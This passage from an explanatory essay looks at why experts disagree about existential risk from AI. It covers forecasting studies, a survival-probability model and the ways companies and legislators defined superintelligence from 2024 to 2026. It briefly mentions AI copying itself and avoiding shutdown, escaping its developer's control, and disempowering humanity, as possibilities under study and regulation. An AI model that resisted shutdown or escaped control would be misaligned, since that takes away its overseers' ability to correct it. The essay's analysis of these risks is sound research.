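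The forecasters finished a month before the release of ChatGPT, so their estimates are old. Their discussions during the tournament are more informative. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two sides discussed the risks for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither changed the other's views very much.

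### When both sides used the same definition

The institute then looked for the reasons. In April and May 2023 it brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary published in 2024, describe how the two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to one another. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. (The peer-reviewed version is *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).)

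During the project, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that they hadn't changed their estimates because of the project's arguments.

The participants had a shared definition of "powerful AI". It meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The worried group's median chance that such AI would exist by 2100 was 88%, and the sceptics' was 90%. If we assume that all the risk comes from powerful AI, we can divide each group's estimate of catastrophe by its estimate of arrival:

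0.20 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 23%

0.0012 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.13%

Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide, because different people may be in the middle each time. The groups differed about 170-fold both before and after the division. They had the same definition and the same forecast, so neither explains their disagreement about risk.

The estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers show the same pattern. Kokotajlo and Thorstad nearly agreed about when APS systems would be feasible, but Kokotajlo's overall risk estimate was more than three million times Thorstad's.

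The institute's definition of powerful AI specifies how many domains the AI must lead in but not how big the lead must be, so an AI that was 1% better than people in almost every kind of mental work would qualify. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one important source of disagreement was how long it will take for AI to have capabilities "far beyond those of humans in all relevant domains", a threshold very close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

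The two groups could therefore have disagreed mainly about whether superintelligence will arrive this century. If, for illustration, everyone thought superintelligence would bring a 25% risk of catastrophe, the worried group's 20% estimate would imply an 80% chance that it arrives by 2100, and the sceptics' 0.12% would imply about a 0.5% chance. If everyone instead gave it an 80% chance of arriving, the worried group would have to put the risk if it arrives at 25%, and the sceptics would have to put it at 0.15%. The published medians are consistent with either explanation or a mixture of the two.

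Another answer suggests that arrival matters a good deal. The institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues list two open questions: why the sceptics expected such a long delay between powerful AI and this displacement, and when they would expect superintelligence, "suitably defined". A clear definition of superintelligence would have helped the researchers find out where the two groups disagreed, but it wouldn't have removed the 405-year difference between their medians.

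The groups also disagreed about questions that don't depend on the definition, including how often AI would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would stay difficult even for advanced AI, and how well society would respond. Some sceptics thought an AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or that people would still have to do a long list of awkward tasks.

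### Deadlines, and what counts as a disaster

The two groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked a broader question. This question covered the next thousand years instead of the period to 2100, and it counted very low human well-being and major falls in population as well as extinction. The median estimate was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the sceptics.

The sceptics still did not accept the worried group's forecast for this century, even though a 170-fold difference had shrunk to a difference of a third. They thought the same kinds of trouble might come much later or take a milder form. The smaller difference doesn't show that the original disagreement was mostly about deadlines and definitions, because people can agree about a long period and still disagree completely about a shorter one.

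A rough calculation suggests that the later date can't be the whole explanation. Rosenberg and colleagues say the sceptics spread their probability fairly evenly over the thousand years. If they had spread it perfectly evenly, about 2.3 percentage points of their 30% would have fallen between 2023 and 2100. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe in that period at 0.12%, about a nineteenth of that. The sceptics must have thought this century was much safer than a typical later one, or that most bad outcomes would fall short of an existential catastrophe, or both.

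The expected timing of a catastrophe also affects what people should do. Someone who expects one in 2700 has little reason to pause AI development now, even if their total risk estimate is close to that of someone who expects one in 2040.

### Why eight weeks of argument changed so little

The researchers asked participants to look for cruxes, especially events before 2030 that would change their views about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between their forecasts by only about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%.

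The sceptics generally said that real demonstrations would change their minds more than theoretical arguments. The break-ins of 2026 are at least partly demonstrations of this kind, so the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% may be out of date. The questions most likely to change the worried group's minds had more to do with progress in alignment research. Evidence that resolved one group's doubts might therefore not change the other group's view.

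If the participants had only been using words differently, they would probably have found this out over eight weeks of video calls and written discussion. In follow-up surveys, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, though they may still have missed something. The worried group began its own summary by saying that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely. A commenter on the results noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried position left this out.

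Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to broader views about the world. The sceptics started from the assumption that things usually change slowly. The worried group started from the fact that when a more intelligent species arrives, others have often died out, as large mammals did on most continents. The worried participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. Another commenter suggested that they had to rely on them, since people predicting something unprecedented can't just point to the historical record.

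Participants in both groups also regarded a change of mind among their own peers as one of the most informative signs. This is sensible if their peers are well informed, but it makes it harder for anyone to be the first to change their mind.

The project had only 22 participants, and the institute chose them because they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested some of the worried participants. We therefore can't infer from the results how much of the disagreement among AI researchers in general comes from definitions. But the results show that a large disagreement can persist when both sides have agreed on terms and had plenty of time to talk.

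### Tools and agents

The best evidence for a disagreement about concepts comes from *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not spent weeks on the subject. Their views fell into two clusters, one of AI as a controllable tool and the other of AI as an uncontrollable agent.

Many of the experts surveyed knew little about the arguments. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Still, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

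One interpretation is that some experts are calm because nobody has explained the argument to them, in which case better explanations would raise their estimates. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, which would produce the same pattern. Familiarity isn't enough by itself to raise estimates, since Thorstad and Garfinkel know the arguments well and still give very low ones.

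The contrast between a tool and an agent also isn't quite a difference in definitions of superintelligence. Two people could accept Bostrom's definition, which is based on the AI's abilities, and still disagree about whether something that met it would have plans of its own, as Drexler and his critics did. Carlsmith's definition of an APS system settles this by including planning, but people can then disagree about whether anyone will build such systems.

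### Estimating the risk without the word

If confusion about intelligence were the main source of disagreement, removing the concept should greatly reduce the disagreement. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) come close to removing it in *AI Survival Stories*. They ask what will happen if AI becomes "extremely powerful", meaning capable enough to threaten humanity's survival. They don't need to say whether it would become that capable by being cleverer than people, faster or more numerous.

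Their method is to list the ways in which humanity might survive. The science may prove too difficult, so that AI never becomes powerful enough. People may ban the research. AI may become extremely powerful but have goals that allow us to live. Or people may reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy them. If s₁ to s₄ are the chances that each of these saves us when the ones before it have failed, the probability of destruction is

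P = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄)

The four needn't be independent because, as *What are the odds?* (2025) points out, each layer of safety enters the model only once the previous ones have failed. The table shows some examples that Cappelen and colleagues work through.

| Imaginary forecaster | Science too hard | Ban | Safe goals | Reliable oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
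| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's total is 6,561 (9⁴) times the strong optimist's because their estimates differ ninefold at each of four steps. Neither of them has mentioned intelligence, and they could agree on the meaning of every term.

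Some of this disagreement could still be about definitions. "Extremely powerful" implies danger by definition, much as Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of superintelligence implies victory. A forecaster who thinks that only a superintelligence could threaten humanity, and that nobody will ever build one, will give a high probability to the first way of surviving. Cappelen and colleagues answer that millions of human-level AIs in charge of weapons and much of the economy might be threat enough, a scenario they call "supernumerosity". A forecaster who accepts this should give the first way of surviving a lower probability.

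Even if this argument led the optimist and the pessimist to agree about the first step, their estimates would still differ 729-fold because of the other three steps, which concern bans, the goals of AI and the reliability of oversight.

Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is at least 5%. In one of their arguments, someone gives an 80% chance that a technical barrier or a ban will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, which leaves a 20% chance that it does. To keep the total risk below 5%, this person must be more than 75% confident that good goals or good oversight would then save us. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument doesn't show that such confidence is mistaken. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the arithmetic and remain optimistic, because they are quite confident that people can control capable systems.

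### The same number for different events

The 5% in this argument and Carlsmith's original 5% are probabilities of different events. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070 and covers only misaligned AIs that seek power. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and include misuse by terrorists.

They also define disaster differently. They count extinction, a drastic and long-lasting fall in population, and a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. They don't count a future in which AI holds political power but leaves people free in their personal lives. Carlsmith would count that future if the loss of power were permanent and people hadn't chosen it. So some futures count only toward his estimate, and many count only toward theirs.

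In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues treat the boundaries of "existential risk" as choices that can be more or less useful for a given purpose, not as discoveries about what the term really means. One critic, Kate Vredenburgh, would include a future in which people survive for a long time with very poor lives. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would change the risk estimate much, because an AI that drove people down to subsistence by competing with them for resources would probably go on to drive them below it.

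Which ways of surviving an estimate includes can matter as much as how it defines its terms. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung argues that Cappelen and colleagues may overestimate the risk because they leave some out. In one of these, many superhuman AIs exist and those with good goals restrain the others. If a fifth way like this had a 20% chance of working after the other four failed, every total in the table would fall by a fifth, and the moderate optimist's 6.25% would become 5%.

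Cappelen and colleagues estimate risk by listing ways humanity could survive. They accept that this gives an upper bound on the risk, but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away. The friend could have a reason that isn't on the list, but that would be surprising. Carlsmith instead lists six steps of one route to disaster, and he calls his result a lower bound because disaster could happen without all six. Two people with identical beliefs might therefore report different estimates if they used different methods.

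### Testing definitions directly

No published study appears to have tested how much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from different definitions of superintelligence. AI Impacts varied its wording, but not in a way that tests this. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest future research on the effect of better definitions, and say that their own definition of an AI takeover may not have matched people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

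A simple experiment could test whether definitions affect risk estimates. Researchers could recruit sceptics and worried people and assign them at random to read Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, Carlsmith's definition of an APS system or no definition. Everyone would then estimate the probability that AI of any kind will cause human extinction by 2100. Because all three groups would be answering the same question, their estimates should be roughly the same. If they weren't, the wording would be affecting people's judgement, as it did when AI Impacts asked about tasks and occupations.

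The researchers could then ask how likely the AI in the definition is to exist by 2100, and how likely extinction would be if it did. The answers should depend on the definition, because a superintelligence is less likely to arrive than an APS system and probably more dangerous if it does. If sceptics and worried people who had read the same definition gave much closer answers than sceptics and worried people who had read none, differing definitions would explain a good part of the disagreement.

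Even with a shared definition, people might picture different machines. Bostrom's definition, for example, doesn't specify how large the lead over humans must be, so a sceptic might imagine a brilliant adviser while a worried person might imagine something that could defeat every army on Earth. To detect such differences, the researchers would have to ask what people thought the machine could do, such as whether it could design a weapon without human help or keep its own servers running if people tried to switch them off.

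## Superintelligence as a stated goal of companies and governments since 2024

While researchers were asking people to forecast superintelligence, several companies announced they would build it. Politicians then proposed to ban it, and the American government named a diplomatic channel after it. Critics can therefore no longer dismiss it as a concept only risk theorists use. But the companies and lawmakers using the word disagree on what it means, and some of their definitions would cover AI that is no better than a skilled person.

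### How the word became a goal

Until 2024, AI companies usually said they were aiming for AGI. OpenAI has defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, according to *Time*. DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began with the specific goal of building AGI, as Anthony Aguirre points out in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development.

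In June 2024, OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded a company with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy to pursue superintelligence directly, as Fortune (2024) reported. The founding statement of Safe Superintelligence Inc. describes superintelligence as "within reach" and promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", but it doesn't say what would count as one, so outsiders can't tell how close the company is to finishing. ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"* defined the term as AI systems smarter than humans. In Constellation Research's *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches*, an analyst named Mehta said he would be surprised if the founders themselves were clear about their milestones.

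OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, changed his company's stated aim more gradually. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) wrote that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away. Three to five thousand days would put it between late 2032 and mid-2038. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". *Time* noted that the company had previously stressed that its mission was AGI, not superintelligence. Two weeks later, Altman was trying to calm excitement over rumours that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, according to Nolan (2025) in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*.

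In June 2025, Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* described OpenAI as, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company". The company's official mission hadn't changed, though. OpenAI's *Ten years*, published that December, still describes a path towards AGI that benefits everyone.

*The Gentle Singularity* doesn't define superintelligence either. Altman says nobody knows how far beyond human-level intelligence AI can go, and expects it to speed up science enormously. He also says that ChatGPT is, in some big sense, "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived", because hundreds of millions of people rely on it. This claim is based on how widely people use ChatGPT rather than how clever it is, so it reflects the distinction between power and capability that Narayanan and Kapoor insist on.

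Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. That July, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that superintelligence is "now in sight". As evidence, he said that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, though he gave no measurements. In September, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the goal.

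Microsoft joined them in November. In *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) explain that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had limited what its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, could do. So the timing of the announcement reflects Microsoft's new commercial position at least as much as any discovery about what AI could become.

### Everything, one field, or a personal assistant

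In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) defines superintelligence more clearly than the others do. He writes that AGI matches human performance at all tasks and that superintelligence goes far beyond it. This definition is at least as demanding as Bostrom's. But he then says that Microsoft isn't trying to build such a system. Its "humanist superintelligence" would consist of systems that tend to specialise in one domain, with limits on their autonomy.

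Suleyman's main example is medicine. Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of a set of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while human doctors solved at most about 20%. A system that diagnoses rare diseases better than any doctor would be very valuable, but like AlphaGo, it would not be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. Suleyman describes the "medical superintelligence" he expects in the next few years as having expert-level performance at diagnosis, which would match the best doctors but not necessarily surpass them.

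He narrows the goal because he accepts much of the case for worrying about the broader one. He says that nobody he has met can explain reassuringly how people would contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. In an interview with Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, he called accelerating at all costs a "crazy suicide mission". Microsoft would accept less than the maximum capability in return for control. Suleyman therefore keeps the word but gives up the generality that Bostrom made part of its meaning. (The division isn't perfectly neat, because he also wants everyone to have an AI companion for learning and everyday life, which would need to know about a great many things.)

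Meta uses "superintelligence" to describe a personal assistant. Everyone would have a "personal superintelligence" that understands their goals and helps them create things, have adventures and be better friends, probably through glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears. Mark Zuckerberg contrasts this with companies that want to automate all valuable work and leave people living on a share of the proceeds. The assistant could be far more intelligent than its owner, but nothing he describes requires it to be. Goldman (2025) asked why the pitch felt so underwhelming when the company was spending so much, in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI 'superintelligence'*.

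Safe Superintelligence Inc. and Altman presumably use "superintelligence" to mean AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. Sutskever's company calls safety the most important technical problem of our time, which it would be unlikely to say about a diagnostic tool. Time reports that Altman once called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject, so he knows the broad sense of the word. Wu's goal also fits this sense, since he presented it as a stage beyond AGI.

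These differences affect the argument about catastrophe. An assistant that equals a clever person would threaten humanity only if some other argument were correct, such as Karnofsky's about the number of AIs or the argument that institutions will stop needing people. A hundred million personal assistants running on the same weights might be a problem even if none was brilliant. Zuckerberg presents the assistant as a way to spread power among individuals, but his company would presumably train and run it. He acknowledges that superintelligence will raise new safety concerns and that Meta must be careful about what it releases openly.

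### What the 2025 Statement would prohibit

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The statement has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

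The sentence that people signed doesn't define superintelligence, and the institute has explained the term in two ways. The Statement's own page describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces the press release, which requires only that AI outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. An AI that is slightly better than anyone at two thirds of mental work and hopeless at the rest would be prohibited under the press release's definition but not under the Statement page's. Neither version specifies whether "all humans" means each person separately or humanity working together, an ambiguity that has troubled definitions since Good's.

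The Statement's page also says that many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building AI of this kind in the coming decade. That is a reasonable guess about what several of them want, but it goes beyond what they have written. Sutskever's company, Altman and Zuckerberg published no definition of superintelligence, and Suleyman gives a similar definition only to explain that Microsoft has a different goal.

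The campaign and Microsoft want rather similar things. In its press release, the institute recommends controllable tools that solve specific problems in health, energy and education, and two of Suleyman's three main examples are medicine and clean energy. A company could therefore build much of what Suleyman calls superintelligence without breaking the prohibition on superintelligence.

Signatories describe the request differently as well. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the production web story, says it is only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense. That is true if scientists can eventually agree that some design is safe, but otherwise the request would work as a permanent ban. The actor Stephen Fry says that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power we could neither understand nor control. If so, the condition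 of controllability could never be met, but neither of the institute's definitions mentions control.

In a poll of Americans that the institute also commissioned, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation of AI, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% from 100%, but a person can want regulation and still want America to build superintelligence first. The 64% is better evidence of what people think about the Statement, although respondents may have pictured very different machines.

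### Definitions in American bills

A month before the Statement, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, three characteristics. It can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, it can match or exceed people across most domains or tasks, and it could potentially modify itself in ways that might escape human control.

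Because the bill's definition uses the word "match", an AI that only equalled people at most tasks could qualify, provided that it was independent enough and might alter itself. This is closer to Carlsmith's APS system than to Bostrom's superintelligence, since it combines a modest level of ability with agency. The third characteristic in the definition refers to "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity", so a perfectly safe AI could not count as a superintelligence under the bill.

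Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any AI that could match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Today's leading models arguably do that already. The summary also proposed a federal agency to supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence, so, read literally, it might have required companies to destroy products that millions of people use.

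The definition was narrower when Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September. The AI now had to exceed people across most domains, according to the release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Under both versions, an AI can instead qualify by being capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the American government.

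An AI could meet that alternative test without having exceptional general intelligence. One that could hack into and shut down every power station might count, even if it were poor at unrelated tasks. So might a network of ordinary AIs, if a court treated the network as one system. The bill thus uses the term "superintelligence" to cover systems that appear in more modest versions of the argument for catastrophe. This makes sense for a law meant to prevent a catastrophe, but it requires a regulator to judge in advance whether a system could overthrow a government.

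The table compares these definitions with Bostrom's.

| Definition | Level | Breadth | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Far better than humans | Virtually all domains | None |
| Suleyman, general sense | Far beyond human performance | All tasks | None |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Significantly better than all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | None |
| Hardin, press release | Better than all humans | Most cognitive tasks | None |
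| U.S. Senate bill, 2025 | Matches or exceeds humans | Most domains or tasks | Also autonomous and possibly able to escape control |
| Sanders and Casar, first summary | Matches or exceeds humans | A broad range of domains or tasks | Or can disempower humanity |
| Orlando Advocate, later release | Exceeds humans | Most domains | Or can destroy or disempower humanity |

An AI that did almost any office job exactly as well as a skilled person, for a hundredth of the price, would be a superintelligence under Sanders and Casar's first summary. It would also be one under the Senate bill if it were autonomous and might modify itself. It would not meet the other definitions unless it could also disempower humanity. The argument about gradual disempowerment relies on this kind of AI. Anyone who says that the argument doesn't require superintelligence is using the word as Bostrom does, and someone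 using the Senate bill's definition might reasonably disagree.

Sanders and Casar's bill has little chance of passing a Republican Congress, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) explains. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies support the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who was not speaking for his employer, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present path.

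### The White House and China

The Trump administration has also adopted the term. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety procedures without deciding whether any of its systems is superintelligent, so the accord's title may matter less than it seems to.

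Four days earlier, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments can discuss accidents and hacking under either name, but to agree on a limit, they would have to specify what it applies to.

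None of this commits either government to building superintelligence. The closest thing to an official American goal may be a 2024 recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Rendall and colleagues, who quote the proposal, think such a race could end in America being overtaken, in a war, or in people losing control of AI altogether. They also judge that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Wu's speech doesn't refute this, since it expresses a company's ambition rather than national policy, but a rival government could easily treat it as policy.

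### Rules that do without the word

The laws in force or about to take effect mostly do not use the concept of superintelligence. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach.

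California's law also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Applying this definition doesn't require comparing the model's intelligence with a person's.

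The Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate defines superintelligence at length, but its duties apply to developers of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They would have to take part in a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. Officials would use the definition only to assess how close AI was getting to superintelligence and to propose responses, which might include nationalisation. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which MIRI published as its author's personal view, finds a handful of small problems but judges that the bill "looks great" overall.

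A threshold based on computing power is useful because a company knows before training begins whether it will cross it. But computing power is a poor measure of danger. A small model designed for biology could be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements, and as training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities with fewer operations. The Senate bill allows the Secretary of Energy to propose a different test, but Congress would have to approve it.

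The threshold in the California law and the Senate bill is at least cautious by Karnofsky's standards. He assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ operations, ten thousand times the threshold. If he was even roughly right, regulators would be watching AI systems long before anyone built a human-level one.

AI companies' safety frameworks mainly set thresholds for specific capabilities. OpenAI has separate thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. In September 2026 it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the highest level for hacking. Anthropic also has separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. These thresholds can trigger precautions only after somebody has built and tested the model or a very similar one. A ban on developing superintelligence is harder to apply than these thresholds, because a regulator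 has to predict what a system will be able to do before it exists.

OpenAI announces superintelligence as its aim but doesn't use the concept to decide when a model needs more protection. The word may be useful for naming a goal but not for measuring progress towards it. To address this, Aguirre proposes rules about AGI that would limit the computing power companies can use to train and run AI, and make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that lacked one of the three could escape the stricter liability, which would give companies a reason to build tools instead of agents.

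### Ambition or advertising

Some people think companies use the word mainly to sell things. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed the Statement, says that when big technology companies talk about "superintelligence", they really mean AI that imitates people, hooks them on low-quality content and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads". fasterplease, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, is more sympathetic to Altman's optimism but points out that he is not a disinterested observer, and reads Altman's essay as meant to persuade as well as inform.

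The missing definitions support this reading. When money depended on the meaning of AGI, Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on a measurable definition. According to Time, Microsoft was to lose access to OpenAI's models once AGI arrived, and the contract treated AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. Profit is a bad measure of intelligence, but it works fairly well in a contract because it can be counted. Even so, OpenAI's board kept some discretion. Nobody has published a comparable definition of superintelligence, so a company can pursue it for years without missing a target.

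Others take the companies at their word. The Los Angeles Times reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supports the Sanders and Casar bill because he thinks superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong". He has no obvious reason to help OpenAI's marketing by asking Congress to ban its goal. Altman's record also counts against the idea that the word is only advertising. In a 2015 essay, years before OpenAI had a popular product to sell, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He sounded much more optimistic in July 2026, when he expected superintelligence to be "hugely positive", according to Fortune (2026).

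A company may sincerely want to build superintelligence and also benefit from announcing that goal, which can help it recruit and raise money. Safe Superintelligence Inc. has no products to advertise, but it has investors, and its founding statement ends by inviting engineers to join.

The declarations matter for estimates of risk if they make superintelligence more likely to arrive. They are weak evidence that it is possible, because companies would have reasons to say much the same if they were wrong. They may matter more by attracting money and rivals, as one company's announcement makes it harder for the next to set a more modest goal. In the earlier illustration, the probability of catastrophe was 20% with superintelligence and 1% without it. If the industry's efforts raise the chance of superintelligence from 50% to 60%, the total risk rises from 10.5% to 12.4%.

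That increase depends on companies building the kind of system the 20% refers to. A very good medical program or a pair of talking glasses wouldn't raise the figure, even if its maker called it superintelligence. It would be a mistake to combine the high probability of catastrophe under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition with the high probability of arrival under Meta's.

A company can't make a concept coherent by adopting it as a goal. Alchemists spent centuries looking for a substance that would turn lead into gold, and their sincerity was no evidence that it existed. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that companies are spending enormous sums on superintelligence and still call the idea incoherent or impossible. But they would then have to say what the money is likely to produce instead. If the answer is AI that can do most jobs, break into most computers and work without supervision, the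 modest versions of the argument for catastrophe still apply.
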